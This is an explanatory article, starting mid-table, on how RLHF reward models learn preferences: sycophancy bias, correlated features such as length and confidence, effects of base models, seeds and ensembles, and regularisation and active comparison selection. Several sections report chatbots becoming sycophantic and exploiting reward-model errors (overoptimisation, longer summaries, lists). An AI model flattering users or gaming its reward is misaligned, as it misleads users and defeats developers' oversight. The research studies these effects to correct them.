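| Agreeableness | −7.9 points | +3.8 points |

The new examples clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, where the models had differed most from people. Disagreement rose for structure and agreeableness, which the models had chosen no more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, although neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero.

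### Agreement with the user

Annotators may favour responses that agree with the user, a bias known as sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human preference data, which found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. A reward model that fits such choices correctly will reward agreement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' test is harder to interpret because people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. When both choose a feature about half the time, matching averages are weak evidence that they agree on individual pairs, since two independent coin tosses would disagree on 50% of pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges chose the agreeable version about 75–85% of the time.

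Two other studies measure the bias in reward models without tracing its source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses prompts that contain a misconception and scores 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each. It finds that the agreeing responses earn the higher average reward on a significant portion of the prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses only questions on which the reward model ranks the right answer first, then adds a user's suggested answer to the prompt. This excludes cases in which the reward model failed to recognise the right answer, and the paper still lists the bias as unsolved.

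*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward with a separate coefficient for each behaviour in a rubric. Gemma, a Google language model, supplied the labels, guided by a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The coefficient for sycophancy was still positive. Gemma may have favoured sycophantic responses despite the constitution, or those responses may have had other attractive qualities that the rubric omits.

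The paper also fits a version that forbids positive coefficients for undesirable behaviours. This constraint makes the fit worse if the labels favour the behaviour, but if the data leave the coefficient undetermined, it only selects one of many solutions that fit about equally well. The loss of fit could therefore help a developer tell the two cases apart, if there are enough data to measure it.

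A chatbot can become more sycophantic even if the reward gives no weight to agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a theoretical analysis in which whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the base model's responses. If agreeing responses also tend to be more polite, and the reward favours politeness, training will increase both.

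### Changing the weight of one correlated feature

When features are correlated, correcting for one can also affect another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic responses.

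Training a small Llama model with a length penalty did not significantly change its sycophancy, but it did significantly raise its expressed confidence. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, average confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The experiment does not show whether the preference data had left the reward for confidence undetermined or whether annotators like confident answers. Confidence may also have risen because shorter answers leave less room for caveats, whatever the reward model has learned about confidence.

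Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method for removing length bias from five reward models. On one benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But within individual prompts, four of the five models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of these it was stronger than the original correlation. The pooled figure includes differences between prompts, which do not affect how the chatbot ranks its possible answers.

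## Whether the starting model decides what a neural reward model prefers

Training always returns some reward, even where the comparisons don't constrain it. In a linear learner, the starting weights determine the parts of the reward that the data don't. The developer of a neural reward model copies most of its starting weights from a base model and usually draws those of the new reward head at random. Two reward models therefore start out almost identical if they share a base model, but otherwise they may have only the training procedure in common.

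### How far the linear results reach

If the developer freezes the copied network and trains only the head by gradient descent, the features are fixed, so the linear results hold exactly.

They hold approximately if the developer trains the whole network but its weights move only a little. Let θ stand for all the weights in the network and θ₀ for their starting values. For small changes, the reward of a response is

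r(θ) ≈ r(θ₀) + g·(θ − θ₀)

where the gradient g lists how fast the reward changes with each weight at the start. The right-hand side is linear in the change θ − θ₀, so g takes the place of the features. For a pair of responses, the difference between their gradients takes the place of the difference vector. If a new pair's gradient difference is orthogonal to those of all the training pairs, its reward difference stays where the untrained model put it. With three billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, training leaves more than 99.99% of the directions untouched. Most new pairs still overlap with some training pairs, so training changes their rewards to some extent.

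If training changes the features, the linear results apply only by analogy. Suppose a small network computes the reward v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with all three weights starting at 1. The training pairs always differ by one unit of x₁ and never in x₂, and annotators choose the response with more x₁ 98.2% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4. Each update changes v and w₁ by the same amount, so both end at 2. The reward for a unit of x₂ is v × w₂, so it doubles from 1 to 2 even though w₂ never changes. In a linear learner, it would have stayed at 1. The learned reward for x₂ therefore depends on the starting value of w₂ and also on training comparisons that never varied x₂.

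### Ten heads on one frozen network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models with the same base model, data and settings. Their experiment is very close to the exact linear case. They first trained one complete reward model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, on pairs merged from eight public datasets. They then attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, side by side.

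On four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for an accepted response had a mean above 4 and a median above 3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2. Adding a different constant to each head's scores would increase this variance without changing which response any head prefers. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed the reward difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each pair, which cancels such constants. These differences also varied substantially from head to head.

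The paper attributes the disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. But all ten heads received the same batches in the same order, because they shared every pass through the network. The original head had already trained with the full network. Among the nine new ones, the only apparent source of disagreement is their starting weights, although the paper does not describe how they were set.

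Tens of thousands of pairs almost certainly span all 2,048 dimensions, leaving no null space, and some of the labels probably conflict, so the loss should have a single finite solution. But the heads had little time to reach it, because they trained for only 2,060 steps with a form of Adam, at a learning rate that began at 0.00001 and then fell. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight could move much further than 0.01. Common defaults for a head of this size draw starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.013 or 0.02. If the new heads started this way, much of their initial disagreement would have survived regardless of the data, and longer training might have removed it.

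### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

In a larger experiment that also varied the base model, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five versions of each size had the same design and drew on the same body of text, differing only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

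Two of the tasks, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, used human comparisons. Within each size and task, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. To see whether they would also lead to the same behaviour, Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses to the same prompt. The last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same response.

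| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million weights | 65.8% | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 69.3% | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 71.4% | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% | 55% | 44% |

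The reward models had learned a good deal in common, since random picks would agree only about 6% of the time. Still, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on more than half the prompts in every row. The fine-tuning seed also had a large effect, which grew with model size. In models with three billion weights, changing only that seed changed the pick on 43% to 45% of prompts.

Some of these disagreements may involve responses of almost equal quality, so the size of the score differences is more informative. When a three-billion-parameter TL;DR reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave the same picks an average of 2.63, or about 89% of the gain, and those with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35, or about 76%. Some shortfall is inevitable, because the highest of 64 imperfect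 scores is likely to be an overestimate. The gap between 2.63 and 2.35 suggests that reward models with the same pretraining share part of that overestimate.

Training a chatbot against one of the reward models made the reward models' rankings of its responses increasingly different, especially when the penalty for moving the chatbot away from its starting model was weak. The rankings differed most between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

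### What averaging reward models fixes

If reward models disagree because of their random starts, combining their scores should help. In the limit formula for a linear learner, only the null-space part varies with the random start. With starts centred on zero, averaging five runs cuts that part's variance to a fifth. But the average keeps anything the runs have in common, whether or not the data support it.

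Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. The models in a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining seed, while those in a pretraining ensemble each have a different one. The table shows how often a response picked by the three-billion-parameter models beat one from the starting chatbot, as judged by a larger reward model. The ensembles in the table average their members' scores.

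| Method | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons and might share some errors with the models it evaluated, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. Single reward models again did worst on both tasks. The pretraining ensemble's advantage over the fine-tuning ensemble was significant for TL;DR but not for helpfulness.

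Ensembles also helped when used to train a chatbot, but they did not always prevent it from exploiting errors in the reward. Even with a pretraining ensemble of the smallest TL;DR reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger judge's average score from −0.34 to −0.82.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that all the members shared. After training on helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists under three of the five members and under the ensemble. In the preference data, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. On TL;DR, training with an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency using labels for individual texts, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every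 member showed this tendency, and ensembles helped little.

The result for lists is especially revealing because annotators did not prefer them on average. Lists may accompany something else that annotators liked, or the five pretrained models may have represented lists similarly because they learned from similar text. Agreement between runs does not prove that the comparisons determined a preference, since the runs may share a starting point or a bias in training. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the chatbot's responses can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

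Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used five reward models that shared a pretrained network, and scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither method led to the decline in true reward that they sometimes saw with a plain average.

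However, they used another reward model both as the true reward and to label the training data. That model was a fine-tuned language model, so their test could count a flaw common to such models as correct behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and checked the outputs for specific flaws, which may explain why they found problems that ensembles did not solve.

### Freedom and love

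Disagreement between random seeds has no particular direction. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that consistently follow the base model. They used ten leading open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

Christian and colleagues scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model had ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To measure this difference more broadly, they used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words for agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships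 ("family", "friendship"). They ranked the words for 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers about the best thing, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for answers about the worst thing, so it is unlikely that the models score certain words highly regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

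The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is relative, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, on average. The Gemma-based models averaged five for communion and none for agency, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 for communion and 2.33 for agency.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. In prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed in prompts about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked the words higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst, which looks more like a bias towards the words themselves than a difference in values.

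The ten models differ in more than their base. They come from five developers, who used various datasets and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

Christian and colleagues next examined the language models themselves. As answers to the same prompts, agency nouns ranked higher in Llama 3.2 3B and communion nouns higher in Gemma 2 2B, both before and after instruction tuning. To find the largest differences, they gave each token in both vocabularies the score

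½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The difference in logarithms shows which model favours the token, and the average probability keeps tokens that neither model would use from dominating the list. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

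### Matched training runs

To remove the differences between developers, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and other settings, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

They trained both models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, saved each model every 1,000 steps, and ranked the words again for the prompt about the greatest thing. The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. It then levelled off well before the run ended at step 9,578, and it never closed. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

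They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap shrank as the amount grew and nearly closed at around 100,000 comparisons. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so the larger sets also meant more updates, from about 1,600 for the smallest set to 13,000 for the largest. More updates alone probably do not explain why the gap shrank, because thousands of further updates on Skywork hardly changed it. But a falling learning rate, if they used one, could also explain why the gap on Skywork hardly changed.

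In an exploratory test, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. For Qwen, the gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and, if anything, widened. It also remained after training on roughly 100,000 comparisons, so that much data is not always enough to remove the base model's influence.

A large gap appeared even between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But those models kept the base model's original output layer, and their training included a term meant to preserve its ability to generate text, which could also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two influences would take more targeted experiments.

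### Starting weights or features

The random weights of the reward heads cannot explain a consistent difference between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. If developers draw each head's weights independently, the random heads should favour agency in some reward models and communion in others, whichever base model they use. The consistent difference has to come from the network copied from the base model, which affects a linear head only through the features it produces.

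The base model's features can determine what a reward model prefers even when every head starts at zero. Suppose one response in each training pair has one more unit of both agency and communion, and annotators choose it 80% of the time. One base model represents agency on a scale three times as large as communion, which gives the difference vector (3, 1). Another does the reverse, which gives (1, 3). Training moves the weights along the difference vector until the reward difference is ln 4. In the first model, a unit of agency then adds 1.25 to the reward and a unit of communion adds 0.14. In the second, these values are reversed. If a new response has one more unit of agency and one fewer of communion than its alternative, the first model predicts a 75% chance that annotators will choose it, and the second predicts 25%.

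The two runs use the same data, loss and starting head weights, so the difference between them comes entirely from the scale of the features. Changing the units of length had the same effect on the linear learner. If the comparisons also varied agency and communion separately, both models would eventually learn the same reward. This is consistent with the gap between Llama and Gemma shrinking with more data.

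The gap for Qwen could mean that the comparisons still did not fully determine the reward, or it could arise because each base model limits the rewards a head can represent. If neither set of features can express the annotators' preferences exactly, each reward model can have a unique best fit and the two fits can still differ. More comparisons would then not bring them together. Fine-tuning can change the features in these experiments, so the limits on what the head can represent may also change during training.

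Llama and Gemma also differ in size, design, pretraining text, instruction tuning and tokeniser, which splits text into the units the network processes. Any of these differences could affect the scores, so the results of Christian and colleagues are consistent with the linear account but don't prove it. Eisenstein and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, between models that have different pretraining seeds but the same design, tokeniser and pretraining text. But changing the pretraining seed changes both the features and the starting weights, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

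*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when the study separated the reward models by the source of their training data. A base model gives high probability to its own text, which may make features of that text easier for a reward head to use. However, the ranking alone does not show how the preference arises.

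### Varying one thing at a time

The clearest test would keep the base model and data the same and vary the head's initial weights, the data order and the learning rate one at a time. Banerjee and colleagues come closest to isolating the initial weights, with nine new heads, but they trained them only briefly.

Most ensembles vary several things at once. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gives each member a new random final layer and its own random sample of the comparisons, so differences between members reflect both the initialization and the data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, that study found little benefit from ensembles and suggested that this was because the members shared a pretrained network.

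Coste and colleagues trained every reward model in their ensemble on the same comparisons but varied the head's initial weights and the order of the data. Before any chatbot training began, the models disagreed much more when the researchers had deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. This is hard to explain by a null space alone, because with fixed features, the part of the initial weights that survives in the null space does not depend on the labels. However, conflicting labels can increase the effect of data order, as they do in a linear learner, and changes in the features could also have contributed.

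*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared five training runs with different seeds to five runs with one fixed seed. On the Ties part of *RewardBench 2*, the reported variation in reward models' scores was 0.072 across seeds and 0.008 with the seed fixed. The larger variation therefore comes from the seed rather than from small differences in hardware calculations. Variation across the whole benchmark was about 0.011, so a good overall average can hide instability in one kind of question. The seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

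*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, though in language models trained to predict text rather than in reward models. It reports five training runs in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Instead, either change alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, though five runs per condition give only rough estimates.

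The order of the training data has no lasting effect on a linear learner with consistent targets, but in a deep network, a small disturbance to the weights or the data may be enough to lead training to a different solution. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and usually changes it less, so the initial weights and the data order may not have such similar effects there.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also be partly deliberate. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a method that keeps the ensemble diverse by penalising each head for moving away from its random initial weights. The spread of scores then depends on the size of the penalty, and heads can still disagree even about rewards that the comparisons determine. *RewardUQ* also warns that the arbitrary constant in each head's scores inflates the spread further unless training removes it.

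Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds in their matched runs, so they did not measure how much the gap between base models varies from run to run. Studies of language models themselves suggest that the effect of the seed depends on what is measured. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), new seeds only slightly changed models' scores for agreement with a political party. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found larger changes in some cognitive biases, which nearly disappeared with certain seeds and were much stronger with others. A seed is unlikely to have produced the difference between Llama and Gemma, because the split was consistent across ten reward models, but the exact size of the difference in a single pair of runs is less certain.

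None of these studies isolates the effect of the learning rate. Coste and colleagues and Christian and colleagues both used 0.00001, while Eisenstein and colleagues used 0.0001 for their two comparison tasks, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for a useful comparison. A direct test could start two runs from identical weights and train one at half the learning rate for twice as many steps. If the features barely change, both runs should learn nearly the same reward under the linear account, apart from small-batch noise. Training both for longer would also help to distinguish unfinished training from a null space.

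## Ways to make the learned reward unique, and ways to make it right

When comparisons leave part of a reward undetermined, a developer can add a rule that picks one of the rewards that fit, or collect comparisons that rule out the others. A rule is cheap and can guarantee a unique answer, but it contains no information about what people prefer in the missing directions. (Ensembles and pessimism limit the damage from an undetermined reward without determining it.)

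### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty ½κ‖w‖² to the loss, where κ is the strength of the decay. The gradient of this penalty is κw, so every step shrinks the weights a little. For the delta rule this gives

w ← (1 − ηκ)w + η(t − w·x)x

Engineers call this rule leaky LMS, and statisticians call its batch counterpart ridge regression. In a null direction the second term is zero, so each update multiplies that component of the weights by 1 − ηκ. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the component halves about every 690 updates, and the starting weights eventually have no effect.

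With a small enough learning rate, batch training ends at

w = (XᵀX + κI)⁻¹Xᵀt

Adding κI raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by κ, so none is zero, the inverse exists, and the solution is unique. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the solution keeps a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of the value it would have had without decay. For the nearly collinear patterns (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the exact solution was (1, 0). With κ = 0.1, decay keeps 97% of the sum of the weights but only 9% of their difference, which gives weights of (0.53, 0.44). With κ = 0.001, the weights are (0.95, 0.05). The solution is unique for each κ, but it depends on which κ the developer chooses.

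Decay can make the example-by-example rule settle into a small limit cycle when the learning rate is constant, even if the targets are consistent. The penalised solution no longer fits the targets exactly, so the updates from individual examples usually don't vanish there.

The Bradley–Terry loss is either flat or curved upwards in every direction, and the penalty adds a curvature of κ everywhere. The penalized loss therefore has exactly one minimum, even for separable data. If annotators always choose the longer and more accurate response, the sum of the two weights now settles at a finite value instead of growing forever. When the penalty is added to the average loss per comparison, that value is about 3.9 for κ = 0.01 and 5.8 for κ = 0.001. The decay strength κ now sets the scale of the reward, as the stopping time did before.

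In the version where annotators choose that response 80% of the time, weak weight decay gives both features a weight of about 0.69, whatever their starting values. The model then predicts a 50% chance that annotators will choose a response that is one unit longer and one unit less accurate than its alternative. No comparison in the data supports this figure. It comes from weight decay favoring short weight vectors, and it would change if the developer measured length in different units.

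Weight decay also needs many steps to make the learned reward unique. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which several of the reward-model experiments described earlier used, and a decay strength of 0.01, a common default, each step shrinks a weight by one ten-millionth. After 10,000 steps, 99.9% of a component in the null space remains, so training at these settings will end before decay makes the reward unique.

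### Decay towards the base model

Zero is a natural target when shrinking the weights of a new reward head, but a poor one for the network copied from the base model, because a network with all-zero weights computes no useful features. A developer can instead penalise the distance from the copied weights, w₀, with the term ½κ‖w − w₀‖². In a null direction, this penalty pulls the weights back to w₀ wherever training begins.

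The table compares the two penalties in the 80% example, with decay too weak to noticeably change the sum of the weights. In each pair of weights, length comes first and accuracy second.

| Start of the run | No decay | Decay towards zero | Decay towards (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.69, 0.69) | (0.69, 0.69) | (1.44, −0.06) |
| (1.5, 0) | (1.44, −0.06) | (0.69, 0.69) | (1.44, −0.06) |
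| (0, 1.5) | (−0.06, 1.44) | (0.69, 0.69) | (1.44, −0.06) |

Each penalty produces a unique reward, but one predicts a 50% chance that the longer, less accurate response is preferred, and the other predicts 82%. Decay towards the starting weights reaches the same solution as ordinary gradient descent from those weights, so it makes the base model's influence permanent. Developers who train with LoRA and apply decay to the added matrices are doing something similar, perhaps unintentionally, because the model returns to its base weights as those matrices shrink to zero.

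Decay towards zero does not remove the base model's influence either, if that influence comes through the features. In the earlier example with agency and communion, both heads started at zero and so had already reached the shortest solution, yet they predicted 75% and 25% for the same pair. Decay makes the reward unique for a given base model, but that reward can still differ from one base model to another.

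### Centring the rewards

The constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free for each prompt calls for a different rule. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of

(r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

to the loss of each pair. (Their formula adds the term to an objective that training maximises, but it has the intended effect only if it is subtracted there.) Adding a constant c to both rewards leaves their difference alone and changes their sum by 2c. The penalty is therefore smallest when the two rewards are equally far above and below zero. Rewards of 101 and 100 become 0.5 and −0.5.

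Ensembles that use the minimum or median reward need centring. Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and a second gives them 10 and 12. The minimum is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the ensemble chooses A, but only because the first model has a lower additive constant. After centring, the first model's rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and the second's are −1 and 1. The minimum is then −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so the ensemble chooses B. An ensemble that averages the rewards chooses B with or without centring. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses don't need centring, because those labels fix the additive constant.

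Centring puts zero halfway between the responses that annotators happened to compare, so the scores still can't show which prompts the chatbot handles worse.

With a linear reward, the penalty can determine feature weights as well as the constant. The sum of two rewards depends on the sum of the two feature vectors, which may vary in directions where their differences do not. Suppose that all pairs differ by (1, 1), as before, that the head has a bias, and that the pairs' total length and total accuracy vary independently, with nine times as much variance in length. If the weights must sum to 1.386, the penalty is smallest with a weight of 0.14 on length and 1.25 on accuracy, and the annotators' choices did not affect this split.

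### Comparisons in the missing direction

Suppose the developer now collects pairs in which one response is a unit longer and a unit less accurate, so that z = (1, −1), and annotators choose the longer one 30% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. The two kinds of comparison give

length + accuracy = 1.386
length − accuracy = −0.847

and the weights are 0.27 for length and 1.12 for accuracy. Training reaches them from every start, because the difference vectors span the plane and annotators disagree about both kinds of pair. Decay towards zero had predicted 50% for the new pairs and decay towards (1.5, 0) had predicted 82%. Neither unique answer was close to 30%.

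The standard error of the log-odds from n new comparisons is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. With 100 comparisons and a 30% win rate, it is 0.22, which is small enough for the developer to conclude that accuracy matters more than length. Reducing it to 0.1 at the same win rate takes about 480 comparisons.

### Choosing which pair to label

With two features, anyone can see which direction is missing. With thousands, the developer needs a calculation, and the theory of experimental design has supplied one for decades. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to reward models. They start from the Fisher information matrix,

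F = p₁(1 − p₁)z₁z₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)z₂z₂ᵀ + …

where pᵢ is the probability of the choice in pair i. For a large data set in which F has an inverse, F⁻¹ is approximately the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights. A D-optimal design picks the pairs that make the determinant of F as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights are likely to be.

Adding one pair with difference vector z multiplies the determinant by

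1 + p(1 − p) zᵀF⁻¹z

zᵀF⁻¹z is the squared standard error of the pair's predicted reward difference, and it is large when earlier comparisons hardly cover z. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a predictable outcome to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, from which we learn little about either player.

If the labelled pairs don't span the feature space, F has no inverse. The Bayesian version of the design adds a multiple of the identity matrix to F, which corresponds to a normal prior on the weights, centred at zero. Weight decay adds the same term to the curvature of the loss. In the design, the term helps to choose which pair to label next, and it need not determine the final reward estimate.

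Suppose annotators have labelled 100 pairs that differ by (1, 1), with p = 0.8, and the developer adds the identity matrix to F. One more pair of the same kind raises the determinant of the sum by about 1%. A pair that differs by (1, −1), for which the current model predicts p = 0.5, raises the determinant by 50%.

Larger differences are more informative up to a point. With the weights 0.27 and 1.12, a pair that differs by (3, −3) carries about three times as much information as one that differs by (1, −1). A pair that differs by (10, −10) carries only a tenth as much as the (1, −1) pair, because nearly everyone chooses the accurate response. Simpler selection rules consider either the predicted probability or the difference, but not both. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, even if they repeat a direction that the data already cover. A rule based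 only on difference vectors can pick pairs for which the choice is almost certain.

Shen and colleagues apply the calculation to the features that feed the network's last layer. They score a pool of unlabelled pairs, send the best batch to annotators, retrain the model and repeat. Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so they approximate it by ranking pairs according to how much each one affects the score. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical designs performed best and were stable across set-ups.

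They also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. The prompts' constants do not cancel in these comparisons, as they do when both responses answer the same prompt, so enough of them would determine every prompt's constant relative to the rest. This assumes that people can sensibly judge, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

Work on choosing comparisons is growing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten recent works on it, including *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), and notes that several recent papers adapt D-optimal design.

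D-optimality gives every direction of the weights equal importance, so it can waste labels on directions in which a chatbot's responses never vary. G-optimality instead minimises prediction error on a list of responses that the developer specifies. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because it needs no such list, but a developer who knows how the reward will be used has a good reason to supply one. Every design is also limited by its pool, so if the pool contains no short accurate response to compare with a long inaccurate one, no selection rule can choose that pair.

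### Telling people what the learner does not know

The optimal design treats a choice as evidence about every feature that differs between the responses, but people may not have paid attention to all of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem using demonstrations where a person guides a robot arm through a task. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, the distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The paper's model multiplies each feature's weight by an attention coefficient. When that coefficient is zero, any weight for that feature fits the demonstrations equally well.

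Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying first uses a language model to remove features that are irrelevant to the task. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations, compares this variance with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not optimise the feature, and finds the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern. The robot names what it is unsure about (for example, how to handle the distance to the laptop) and asks for new demonstrations. The learner relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the neglected features and on the original ones for the other features.

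Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The score was the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, as a share of the full range of true rewards.

| Guidance before the new demonstrations | Average change in score |
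|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation condition differed significantly from the other two, but most of the gain came from the weighting. Without it, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanations still affected participants, who reported concentrating on the named feature and whose demonstrations varied more on the others. The explanations also justify using the weighting, because the learner has information about what people were told to attend to only when an explanation is given.

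The method assumes that the variances of different features are independent given which features people optimised, though the paper acknowledges that real features are often correlated. It could also misclassify a constant feature as a well-taught one. For example, if nothing in the scene ever brought the cup near the laptop, the distance between them would vary little whether or not the person was trying to control it.

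In a follow-up by the same team, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the new demonstrations with comparisons. They build an informed prior, which acts like weight decay with a different setting for each feature. It pulls the weights of well-taught features towards the values learned from the demonstrations and the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. It leaves the weights of neglected features free within an overall limit on the length of the weight vector. The robot then asks for a comparison of the two trajectories with the highest expected information gain. These pairs tend to differ in the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

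In simulations of two tasks, with one or two neglected features, this prior recovered 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. Part of the advantage came from discarding misleading evidence in the demonstrations, before the better questions had any effect.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to answer ten questions per task, with and without the informed prior, and with and without an explanation of which feature to consider. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the experimenters had told participants what to value and had told the robot which features were neglected.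 The study therefore tests whether good questions help once someone has identified the neglected features.

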